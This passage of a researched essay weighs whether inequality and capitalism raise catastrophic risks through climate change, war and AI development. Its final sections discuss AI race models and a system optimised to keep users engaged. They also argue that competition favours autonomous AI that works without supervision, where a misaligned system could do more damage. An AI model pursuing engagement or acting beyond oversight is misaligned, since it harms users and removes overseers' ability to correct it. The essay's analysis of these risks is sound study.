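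Chancel and Rehm warn that no carbon footprint measures responsibility without further assumptions. A person with a few shares in a power company can't close its coal plants, and the plants keep running if she sells her shares. Someone who controls the company can choose to close them, so footprints based on ownership matter most for the very richest people.

### Would a more equal country emit less?

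If rich people emit so much more, moving money from rich to poor might seem an obvious way to cut emissions. But the effect of a transfer depends on what each household does with one more or one fewer dollar, which can be very different from its average. Sager (2019), in *Income inequality and carbon consumption*, measured this for the United States by matching surveys of household spending to the carbon dioxide that each kind of product releases. He plotted the results as environmental Engel curves, which show how a household's emissions change with its income. With y as income after tax in thousands of dollars, his simplest curve for 2009 is

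emissions in kg = 17,360 + 333.7 × y − 0.538 × y²

The minus sign in front of the last term makes the curve flatten as income rises. For two households it gives:

| Income after tax | Total emissions | Average per $1,000 | From the next $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 32.7 tonnes | 654 kg | about 280 kg |
| $100,000 | 45.3 tonnes | 453 kg | about 226 kg |

The richer household emits 12.6 tonnes more. Yet if the government takes $1,000 from it and gives the money to the poorer one, emissions fall by about 226 kg in the first home and rise by about 280 kg in the second. The total goes up by roughly 54 kg. Holding family size, age, education and similar differences constant, the two marginal figures become 197 and 172 kg, and the increase shrinks to about 26 kg. (Sager's text gives 210 and 197 kg here because it leaves out a factor of 2, which his formula for transfers includes.)

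Sager predicts that complete equality of income would raise American household emissions by 2.3%, and that Sweden's income distribution would raise them by 1.5%. These effects are small compared with that of technology. If firms had still been using 1996 technology in 2009, household emissions that year would have been about 70% higher. His method covers only what people consume, so it attributes to a billionaire the emissions from her flights but not those from her steelworks, and his sample excludes incomes above $400,000.

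Other evidence is mixed. *Unequal Climate Policy in an Unequal World* (Belfiori, Carroll and Hur, 2024) also finds that poorer households emit more per dollar they spend. By contrast, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, expects redistribution in Canada to cut emissions, though its study doesn't identify a single mechanism.

In *The inequality-emission dilemma*, Angel, Berthe and colleagues (2026) studied 156 countries from 1995 to 2020, measuring inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. In their simplest model, a 0.01 fall in the Gini was associated with about 1% more emissions from consumption when it came from more equal pre-tax incomes, and 1.35% more when it came from taxes and transfers. Some of these estimates were no longer statistically significant once the model included factors such as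 urbanisation and renewable energy. Angel and colleagues think higher wages are better for the climate than transfers because higher wages bring status and political influence, which people can use to demand climate policies. That would explain the difference, but the regressions don't test it directly.

*The Climate Cost of Inequality* (Flechtner and Middelanis, 2025) may explain why the studies disagree. Within a country, it finds a modest trade-off between equality and lower emissions, as Sager did. But households with the same income emit more in countries with higher inequality. Governments in unequal countries may build fewer railways and regulate polluters less, which could explain the difference, but these countries also differ from more equal ones in many other ways. Greater equality might therefore reduce emissions over decades by changing what governments do, even though redistributing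 income would itself raise emissions slightly.

### Can an economy grow while its emissions fall?

Post-growth economists put more of the blame on growth, which capitalism encourages because firms reinvest their profits in order to sell more. Their argument starts from an identity:

emissions = output × emissions per unit of output

If output grows by 2% a year and emissions per unit of output fall by 3%, total emissions fall by about 1% a year. Economists call this absolute decoupling. In relative decoupling, emissions still rise, but more slowly than output. Post-growth economists accept that both happen, but argue that absolute decoupling cannot happen fast enough.

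Our World in Data lists France, Germany, Sweden, Romania and several other countries that have cut their emissions while their economies grew. Moving factories abroad can't explain all of this, because American emissions have dropped a lot since 2005 even when imports are counted. A study of 113 countries by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, also counts imports. It found that economies with 92% of world output achieved either absolute or relative decoupling between 2015 and 2023 (Green, *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*). The 92% includes countries whose emissions were still rising. According to the group's press release, quoted by Human Progress, 43 countries with 46% of world output achieved absolute decoupling, meaning their emissions fell while their economies grew, up from 32 countries in the previous decade.

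*World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* (Freire González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond-Bara, 2024) studied 164 countries and found that, globally, higher incomes still go with higher emissions, though the link is weakening. Fossil fuel emissions reached another record in 2025, at around 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The strongest post-growth evidence is about speed. In 2023 Jefi Vogel and Jason Hickel examined 36 high-income countries and found 11 that had achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019. At the rates they had managed, these countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. Vogel and Hickel concluded that rich countries should stop aiming for growth. Some arithmetic shows how much that would help. The table gives the time an economy would need to cut its emissions by 95%, for two invented rates of improvement:

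| Yearly fall in emissions per unit of output | Output grows by 2% a year | Output does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 281 years | 98 years |
| 10% | 35 years | 28 years |

If technology improves slowly, ending growth saves a great deal of time, but the process still takes 98 years, which is far too long. If technology improves quickly, ending growth saves only seven years. So emissions per unit of output must fall rapidly whether or not growth ends. A post-growth economist can reply that ending growth would help them fall, because a country that needs less energy can replace its coal plants sooner. But people in a stagnant economy might also have less money and patience for replacing them.

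Capitalism has contributed to clean energy technology as well as to economic growth. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023 as manufacturers competed on price. Governments also played a large part. German subsidies created much of the early market, and Chinese state support funded many of the factories.

### The record of the planned economies

By the late 1980s, communist East Germany emitted around 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person each year and capitalist West Germany about 12, even though West Germans were far richer. This suggests that profit is not the main cause of environmental damage. The comparison is unusually good because the two halves started with the same language, history and level of technology. However, some of the difference comes from geology, since East Germany relied on lignite, a dirty and inefficient form of coal.

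The Soviet Union and its allies typically used far more energy than Western Europe to produce the same value of goods, perhaps twice as much, although nobody can measure Soviet output precisely. Factory managers had to meet targets for tonnes of steel or cement. Energy was cheap, and they gained little by saving it. Tonnage was a poor measure of what people needed, as profit is when companies pay nothing for the pollution they cause.

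Soviet planners also knowingly damaged the Aral Sea, once the fourth-largest lake in the world. From about 1960, the government diverted the lake's two feeder rivers to grow cotton in the desert. Soviet engineers expected the lake to shrink and considered the cotton worth more than the fish. By 1990 the lake had lost more than half of its water, its fishing industry had collapsed, and winds were carrying salt and pesticide residues from the dry bed into nearby towns. The damage continued after the Soviet Union ended because the newly independent states kept irrigating.

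These cases are strong evidence that environmental destruction doesn't require profit. Industrial growth with few limits on pollution seems to be enough. The cases don't show that profit is harmless, and the Soviet Union was also under competitive pressure, as it was with biological weapons. A dictatorship is also a poor test of how a democratic planned economy would treat the environment. East Germany made its environmental data secret in 1982, so its citizens had little chance to object.

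### Who blocks action?

Fossil fuel companies knew about climate change early. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the forecasts Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with what happened later. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, yet the company spent years publicly casting doubt on climate science. The sociologist Robert Brulle counted over $2 billion spent on climate lobbying in the United States between 2000 and 2016. Industries that climate policy would hurt, such as fossil fuels and transport, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about ten to one.

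A company can pay lobbyists and still lose, so spending doesn't prove influence. The best attempt to measure lobbying's effect is a 2019 study by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode of the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have limited American emissions and let firms trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but died in the Senate. At the time, people could bet on whether a law of this kind would pass. Meng and Rode compared movements in the betting odds with movements in share prices to estimate how much each firm stood to gain or lose, and then estimated how its lobbying had changed the bill's chances. They concluded that lobbying had lowered the probability of the law from 55% to 42%, and that firms expecting to lose lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain.

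A drop of 13 percentage points is a large effect for one campaign, and there have been many such campaigns. But the bill had only about an even chance to begin with, and Chancel and colleagues note that parts of the public have also resisted climate policy when it raised their costs. In Washington State, voters rejected a carbon fee in 2018 after oil companies spent about $30 million to defeat it, but they had rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by a slightly larger margin, when its opponents had spent far less.

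Many of these interests are governments. Chancel and colleagues cite research that traces 72% of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since the Industrial Revolution to 122 producers. The two largest are China's coal industry and the former Soviet Union, followed by state-controlled Saudi Aramco. Saudi negotiators have slowed climate talks for decades to protect the country's oil income.

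Norway helps to separate the effects of inequality from those of fossil fuel wealth. It has some of the lowest income inequality in the world, taxes carbon heavily, and almost none of the new cars sold there run on petrol. It also keeps looking for more oil and gas to export, mostly through a company that is two-thirds state-owned. Greater equality may make it easier for a country to cut its own emissions, but a country that depends on oil income has a reason to keep selling oil, however evenly it shares the money.

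### AI's electricity

The race to build AI adds a new source of demand for electricity. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected this to more than double to around 945 by 2030, mainly because of AI. Generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. That figure includes ordinary computing, such as video streaming and office software, so AI's own share is smaller.

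In the agency's fastest-growth scenario, the figure reaches about 500 million tonnes by 2035. This would make climate targets harder to meet, but it would still be a little over 1% of present emissions. The agency also estimated that existing uses of AI, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 if widely adopted, but warned that nothing currently ensures this. AI's electricity use is a small part of the climate problem, though it is a serious problem for some local power grids.

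### Could climate change threaten survival?

The United Nations Environment Programme's 2025 assessment gives central estimates of about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.3–2.5°C if governments keep all their pledges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, but it can't confidently exclude 2°C or 5°C. Warming could therefore be much greater than expected even if emissions follow the expected path.

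Even so, heat alone seems very unlikely to kill everyone. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated how much warming would make heat and humidity high enough to kill a healthy person resting in the shade within hours. Some regions would start to reach that point at about 7°C of warming, and most of the places where people now live would reach it at 11–12°C. That would be an unprecedented disaster, but cooler regions would remain, and projected warming for this century is far lower. This is largely why Ord's figure for climate change as a direct cause was only 0.1%. If he is right, inequality and capitalism could add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the risk through the direct effects of climate change, even if they caused all emissions.

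Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected the worst cases of climate change, especially warming above 3°C and the ways in which one disaster leads to another. They don't claim that extinction is likely. About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and under a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, that number could rise to 2 billion by 2070. Countries with nuclear weapons could then face failed harvests, migration and conflict at the same time.

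A reply by Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie objected that scientists already give too much attention to implausibly high emissions. This is a good objection to the 2 billion figure, since clean energy has made the scenario behind it less likely. It applies less to the argument about knock-on effects, which doesn't depend on extreme warming.

Climate change could also make it harder to recover from another catastrophe. Suppose governments cool the planet by using aircraft to spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, and a war or pandemic then grounds the aircraft. The particles would fall out within a year or two, and the decades of warming they had masked would arrive quickly, when survivors were least able to cope.

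Inequality matters more on these indirect routes than on the direct one, because poor people have less protection. Chancel and colleagues report a projection that the poorest half of humanity will bear 74% of relative income losses from climate change by 2050, and the richest tenth 3%. The poorest half also owns too little to pay for many sea walls or irrigation systems. Climate policy could widen the gap too. If the richest 1% paid for and owned all the new climate investments, their share of the world's wealth would rise from 38% to 46% by 2050.

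Climate change is therefore more dangerous as a risk factor than Ord's 0.1% estimate implies, though nobody knows by how much. Research on armed conflict gives a reason not to assume that the effect is enormous. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts who had disagreed for years about how climate affects conflict. The panel agreed that climate has affected organised armed conflict within countries, but judged that poverty, weak governments and inequality between groups had mattered much more. It expected climate's influence to grow as the world warms.

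## Do inequality and capitalism make a major war more likely?

The experts on Katharine Mach's panel blamed armed conflict within countries on inequality between groups, which differs from inequality between individuals. For years, leading studies of civil war measured only inequality between individuals, using the Gini coefficient, and concluded that inequality made no difference. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch argue in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (2014) that the Gini coefficient does not measure the kind of inequality that leads to war.

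In an invented example, half the people in each of two countries earn $1,000 a year and half earn $3,000, so both countries have a Gini of 0.25. In the first country, each of two ethnic groups is half rich and half poor. In the second, one group is entirely poor and the other entirely rich. Poor people in the second country share a language, a home region and perhaps some leaders, which makes a rebellion easier to organise.

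### Rich groups, poor groups and civil war

Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, compared ethnic groups around the world. No survey covers all their incomes, so the researchers took a map of economic output in 1990 and cut out the area where each group lives. They measured a group's inequality as

inequality = [ln(g ÷ G)]²

where g is output per person in the group's area and G is the average for all groups in the country. The result is zero for a group at the average, and the same for a group twice as rich as for one half as rich. They then recorded which groups had links to a rebel organisation that began fighting between 1991 and 2005. Their main sample covers 3,967 group-years (one group in one year) and 42 outbreaks, so the average risk was about 1% a year.

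Their coefficients imply that inequality multiplies the odds of an outbreak as follows:

| Group | Main sample, 1991–2005 | Extended back to 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Half or twice the average output | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| A third or three times the average | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Shut out of national government | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Both rich and poor groups rebel. In Yugoslavia, the Slovenes and Croats were the richest groups and the Albanians of Kosovo were among the poorest, and all three fought to break away. Poor groups may feel that the country neglects them, while rich groups may resent paying for everyone else.

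The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The eightfold increase shrinks to about twofold when the sample starts in 1946, perhaps because a map of output in 1990 is a poor guide to output in 1950. It shrinks by a similar amount if the sample includes very small groups. War can also make a group poor, but the result held when Cederman and colleagues left out groups that were already fighting in 1990. They found the effect only in wars over territory, and their map-based method may miss the causes of wars for control of a government.

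These results give little support to the idea that billionaires cause civil wars. A wealth tax would hardly change the economic gap between Slovenia and Kosovo, which persisted through four decades of communist rule. Sharing political power may do as much to prevent civil war as sharing wealth.

Civil wars rarely endanger people on other continents unless the country has nuclear weapons or outside powers join in. The First World War shows how badly things can go when outside powers join in. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist who wanted his people free of Austria-Hungary shot the heir to its throne. Within six weeks, most of Europe's great powers were at war.

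### Did surplus wealth cause the First World War?

In 1902 the English economist John Hobson argued that inequality leads rich countries to seek empires. He thought that when incomes are very unequal, workers can't afford much of what factories could make, and the rich save more than they can profitably invest at home. They invest abroad, where returns are higher but property is less safe, and ask their government to protect their money by threatening a debtor or seizing a colony. When several powers do this, they come into conflict. Lenin took up the argument during the First World War, but explained the low returns at home with Marx's theory that profits tend to fall under capitalism.

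Hobson blamed inequality, and thought that higher wages would absorb the surplus and remove the pressure for empire. Lenin thought capitalists would never allow this, so he blamed capitalism itself and thought that only ending it would bring peace.

Hauner, Milanovic and Naidu (2017), in *Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism Prior to World War I*, restated the theory as a model and checked it against data. In the model, a government buys weapons because they make its citizens' foreign property safer:

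yearly gain from more weapons = money invested abroad × fall in the risk premium

The risk premium is the extra return investors demand for the risk of losing their money. In an invented example, investors hold £1 billion abroad, and a larger navy lowers the premium from 3% to 2.9%, which is worth £1 million a year to them. If greater inequality doubles the savings of the rich, and their foreign investment doubles too, the same navy is worth £2 million a year. The government keeps arming until another pound spent on weapons brings in only a pound.

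Much of the evidence fits the idea that inequality and capitalism helped cause the First World War. The richest 1% of people in Britain owned about 70% of its wealth before the war. British net foreign assets grew from 83% of annual national output in 1870 to 181% in 1913. Foreign assets belonged almost entirely to the rich and earned higher returns than similar assets at home, even after adjusting for risk. Countries that owned more foreign assets also kept larger armies. In another version of the paper, Hauner and colleagues found that political control of a territory made investments there less risky.

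The theory explains the war itself much less well. Inequality was very high in 1914, but it had been high for decades and was rising strongly only in Japan, so it can't explain the war's timing. Hauner and colleagues say their model accounts for militarisation "although not war itself". The link between foreign assets and armies may also run partly the other way. The French government encouraged its citizens to lend to Russia after the two countries became allies, so the alliance led to some of the lending. Russia had Europe's largest army but was a huge borrower, and Austria-Hungary, which declared war first, owned little abroad. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Did inequality cause the First World War?*, examines each step of the argument and rejects the conclusion.

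Bankers' behaviour is another problem. Past Speaks' *The Leninist Theory of the First World War* prefers the account in Jonathan Kirshner's book *Appeasing Bankers*, which argues that financiers are usually cautious about war because it threatens their investments. David Lloyd George, Britain's finance minister in 1914, recalled that the governor of the Bank of England had begged him to keep Britain out of the war. But bankers could have helped to pay for an arms race without wanting the war it led to.

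### The capitalist peace

The political scientist Erik Gartzke thinks capitalism has made war between countries less likely. In "The Capitalist Peace" (2007), he studied militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, between pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992. Earlier researchers had found that democracies rarely fight each other. Gartzke found that this effect disappeared once he accounted for economic development, open financial markets and how similar two countries' foreign policies were.

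Gartzke gives two main economic reasons why capitalism can make war less likely. An invader can seize a wheat field or a mine, but much of a modern economy's wealth depends on skills, and skilled people can leave or stop cooperating. Open markets also make threats more informative. If a leader threatens war and investors pull their money out, the threat has cost him something, so the other side has reason to believe him and make a deal before fighting starts. But while rich countries fight their neighbours less, they can also afford to send forces a long way, and Gartzke found that development doesn't reduce distant conflicts in the same way.

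Mousseau (2019), in *Assessing the Capitalist Peace*, defends a version of the theory that capitalism promotes peace. His version is based on how people do business. In some economies, people routinely make contracts with strangers, while in others they rely on family and patrons. He reports that no two countries with contract-based economies have had a fatal conflict with each other in the modern era.

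Critics have disputed both the statistics and the explanation. In *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, Dafoe (2011) found that Gartzke's result depended on a sample that left out certain communist countries and all years before 1966, and on questionable adjustments for region and time. Dafoe argues that the peace between democracies survives. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tests whether financial openness could account for that peace, and finds that the minimum conditions for this explanation hold only for disputes in the 1980s, and only with one of the two measures of democracy. These criticisms mainly concern the claim that capitalism replaces democracy as the explanation, but both could reduce war.

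Duck of Minerva's *Commercial Peace Update* (2005) notes that most open economies belonged to the American security system during the Cold War. West Germany and France may have stayed at peace because they traded freely, because they were democracies, or because they shared an ally and feared the Soviet Union. The data contain few open economies outside that system, so no statistical adjustment can separate these causes well. Britain and Germany are also evidence against the theory that open markets make war less likely, since they traded heavily and let money move freely between them until they went to war in 1914.

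Hobson and Gartzke reach different conclusions, but both expect investors to protect their returns. War threatens property that is already safe, but military force can raise the value of property that isn't. Capitalist countries could therefore stay at peace with each other while using force against weaker ones. Both also think conquest usually leaves the nation as a whole worse off. Hobson complained that the public paid for the soldiers while private investors kept the profit. He thought the few who gained could still get their way, which is more likely where wealth buys political influence.

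Getting rid of capitalists does not make countries peaceful either. In 1969 the Soviet Union and China were both communist and had nuclear weapons. Their troops fought over an island on their border that year, and Soviet officials sounded out foreign governments about an attack on China's nuclear sites.

### Arms makers and leaders in trouble

Arms makers profit from high military spending. In 1909 Britain ordered eight battleships instead of four because it feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced, which turned out to be wrong. One source of the alarm was H. H. Mulliner, the managing director of an arms firm short of naval orders, who had been warning the government since 1906 that Krupp, a German rival, was expanding. But British admirals and newspapers wanted the ships too, so it is hard to tell how much Mulliner influenced the decision.

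From 1934 to 1936, a US Senate committee investigated whether arms makers and bankers had pushed the country into the First World War. It found bribery and enormous profits, but no proof that either group had caused the decision to fight. More generally, arms firms can raise military spending, exaggerate threats and promote exports, but there is little sign that they start wars between great powers. They profit from tension, but a nuclear war would destroy their factories and customers. A planned economy doesn't remove the interest in weapons, since the Soviet Union spent a much larger share of its income on them than the United States did.

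Leaders may also start a fight abroad to distract people from trouble at home. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, three days after large protests against it in Buenos Aires, and the invasion was briefly very popular. But the generals had planned it months earlier, so the protests may have affected the timing more than the decision.

Inequality could make such distractions more tempting. Frederick Solt found in 2011 that national pride is more widespread in more unequal countries, and suggested this is because governments encourage it to distract people from the gap between rich and poor. But more national pride doesn't necessarily mean more war. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in 2003 that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start international crises, perhaps because losing a war is so dangerous for them. Other studies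 find some diversionary effect, so inequality may contribute to some wars this way, but nobody has shown that it does so often.

### From nuclear war to famine

A war between nuclear powers could kill far more people through hunger than through the explosions. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* explains how soot from burning cities spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, and how the colder weather ruins harvests. Rain quickly washes soot out of the lower air, but soot that rises above the rain clouds can stay up for years.

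Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, fed six possible wars into models of the climate, crops and fisheries. Three of them give an idea of the range:

| War | Soot | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
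| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These estimates assume that countries stop trading food. They count the people who would be left without enough to eat if everyone else received just enough to survive. Xia's team found that more than 5 million tonnes of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost every country, and that wasting less food would help only a little.

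The amount of soot is the least certain number. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause much lasting cooling. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and several colleagues replied that Reisner had modelled an area with too little to burn. A 2020 study from Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains. In 2025 the American National Academies reviewed the chain from explosions to food supplies and found large uncertainties at every step. The United Nations has appointed a scientific panel, which is due to report in 2027.

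The severity of the famine would also depend on how people respond. Morgan Rivers and colleagues found in 2024 that continued trade and quick changes to the food system, such as eating grain that now goes to animals and growing seaweed, would greatly reduce it. But governments might not cooperate like this straight after a nuclear war.

Even the worst of these wars would leave more than a billion people alive. The cooling would be weaker in parts of the southern hemisphere, and in Xia's models Australia could still feed itself. The soot would clear after about a decade. This would be the worst global catastrophe in recorded history but well short of extinction, which helps explain why Ord thought great-power war more dangerous as a risk factor than as a direct cause.

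Of these kinds of conflict, war between nuclear powers matters most for human survival, but it also has the weakest evidence linking it to inequality. Inequality between groups helps to explain civil wars, and inequality within rich countries may help to explain colonial expansion before 1914. Nuclear powers have never fought a full-scale war with each other, so there are no cases to test whether inequality makes such a war more likely.

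### The United States and China

Taiwan is probably the most dangerous point of conflict between the United States and China, and it is also where the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But the core of the dispute doesn't depend on chips or Chinese capitalists. China has claimed the island since the communists won the mainland in 1949. The United States and China came close to war over islands near the Chinese coast in 1954–55 and again in 1958, when American commanders considered using nuclear weapons. Mao's government was abolishing private business in those years, and TSMC wasn't founded until 1987.

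The evidence from the dispute over chip exports is more mixed. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the Chinese military's progress. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, wanted to keep selling them. This fits Gartzke's theory better than Lenin's, because a large capitalist firm was pushing for trade and the state for confrontation. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip in April and agreed in July to allow them again. In December it said it would let Nvidia sell a stronger chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue, a bargain that is hard to explain by security concerns alone.

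Other companies gain from the restrictions. Anthropic has publicly supported controls on chip exports, citing national security. The controls also hold back its Chinese competitors, so they could serve both purposes. American AI companies also often cite Chinese competition when they ask for government help or lighter rules. Businesses therefore have interests both for and against conflict, and it would be wrong to treat "capital" as a single lobby for it.

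AI could make war more likely by changing the balance of power quickly. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today each has a 50% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either side. One of them is about to build an AI system that would raise its chance of winning to 80%. Fighting would then be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to that state, so it would leave its rival at most 30 in any settlement. The rival does better by attacking now, which is worth 40, than by waiting and getting at most 30. The state building the AI system could promise not to use its advantage, but its rival would have little reason to believe it.

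The numbers are invented, but political scientists have long used this logic to explain preventive wars. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied a version of it to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive lead, and they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Sabotage could also start a war if the victim treats an attack on its data centres as an attack on the country.

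Two planned economies could face the same problem, but capitalism affects how fast the balance of power shifts. Private investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI, probably more than either government would have spent on its own. Faster progress leaves diplomats less time to reach an agreement and may leave developers less time to make the systems safe. Nobody knows exactly how much of the rivalry is commercial, but the territorial dispute and the fear of falling behind militarily would probably remain under any economic system.

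Trade still gives the United States and China a reason to avoid war. In October 2025 China announced sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. The United States threatened an additional 100% tariff. Within weeks, Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. China suspended its new restrictions for a year, and the United States dropped the tariff threat. Each government had found that the other could seriously damage its economy. Since then, the United States has been trying to secure other supplies of rare earths, and China has been trying to make its own advanced chips. If both succeed, each will be less vulnerable to pressure from the other but will also have less to lose from a war.

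## Does commercial competition make losing control of AI more likely?

Private investment speeds up AI development, and a rival may overtake a developer that stops to make its system safe. The Delphi panel estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics of this kind. Game theorists have tried to work out how strong this pressure is and when it would weaken.

### A race between two developers

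Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced the problem to a small game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, so only that team's safety affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

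Suppose that developer A has a capability of 0.8 and developer B has 0.5, that both know this, and that enmity is 1. If A chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, and B could win with any safety below 0.7. B gets nothing when A wins, so it will overtake if it can do so with any safety at all. A can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. A then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, up to a maximum of 1,

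leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity

With a gap of only 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 90%. With the original gap and an enmity of 0.5, A could set its safety as high as 0.6, because B would then get 0.3 from A's victory (0.6 × 0.5) and could do no better by overtaking.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

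| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A race with more teams is usually more dangerous because the leader has a smaller lead. The average gap between the top two teams is half as large with five teams as with two. Information about where the teams stand also increases the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team without this information has to choose one level of safety for every situation, but a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions almost to zero.

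These percentages depend on harsh assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, every added bit of safety slows a team by the same amount, the winner takes everything, and no regulator, court or customer punishes recklessness. Each team also chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. If safety work made a system more useful, for example, precautions might slow a team only a little, and the race would be much less dangerous. The model also leaves out profit, so its teams could just as well be state laboratories.

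### When would rivals slow down by themselves?

Real developers can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that do this while knowledge of safety advances at a steady rate, regardless of what they do. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, they advance only as fast as knowledge of safety does, even without a government requiring it. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

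The simplest version, with the same yearly risk however far the leader is ahead of safety, shows what profit does without rivalry. Two companies earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety if

yearly risk of disaster < (1 − g) × yearly profit growth from racing

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Suppose that racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year and that safety advances at half their top speed. They would then gain from racing at any risk below 5% a year, which over ten years adds up to a chance of disaster of almost 40%. They would accept this even if they trusted each other completely, because the model counts only their lost profits and not anyone else's life. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would slow down more readily if they cared about the wider harm.

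In the older model, everyone is safer when rivals don't know each other's progress, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, a company that can hide its progress has more reason to break away, because it can build a lead before the other reacts. The newer model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies release new AI systems every few months and watch each other constantly.

There is little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. The experiment was based on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback of their own. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more, but they raised the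 player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, players had nearly double the odds of choosing the unsafe option just after their opponent had chosen it. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this effect was significant only in some versions of the analysis. Every player was in a race, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without one.

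### Does a growth-seeking economy build growth-seeking AI?

Post-growth economists think competition is only part of the problem. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy devoted to endless growth is misaligned with human wellbeing, so people who build AI within it can "hardly expect AI to be aligned". They warn that a superintelligent system might harm humanity in pursuit of growth and treat people as resources. They also say that AI could pose a greater existential risk than climate change or any other ecological problem so far.

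They describe building advanced AI in such an economy as training it to pursue exponential growth, but this is not how companies train AI. Developers score a system on predicting text, pleasing users and completing tasks. A profit-seeking company can make a product that doesn't seek profit, such as a kidney dialysis machine, which just filters blood. An AI system picks up its owners' goal only through the score, as with the chatbot trained to keep people talking.

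The argument is more convincing if it claims only that commercial competition makes misalignment more dangerous, not that it causes misalignment. If a task takes an employee eight hours at $50 an hour, an AI tool that halves the time saves $200, while an agent that does the whole task alone saves $400. Employers will therefore pay more for systems that work without supervision, so competition favors those systems. Autonomy doesn't give a system bad aims, but a system with bad aims can do more damage if nobody is watching it.

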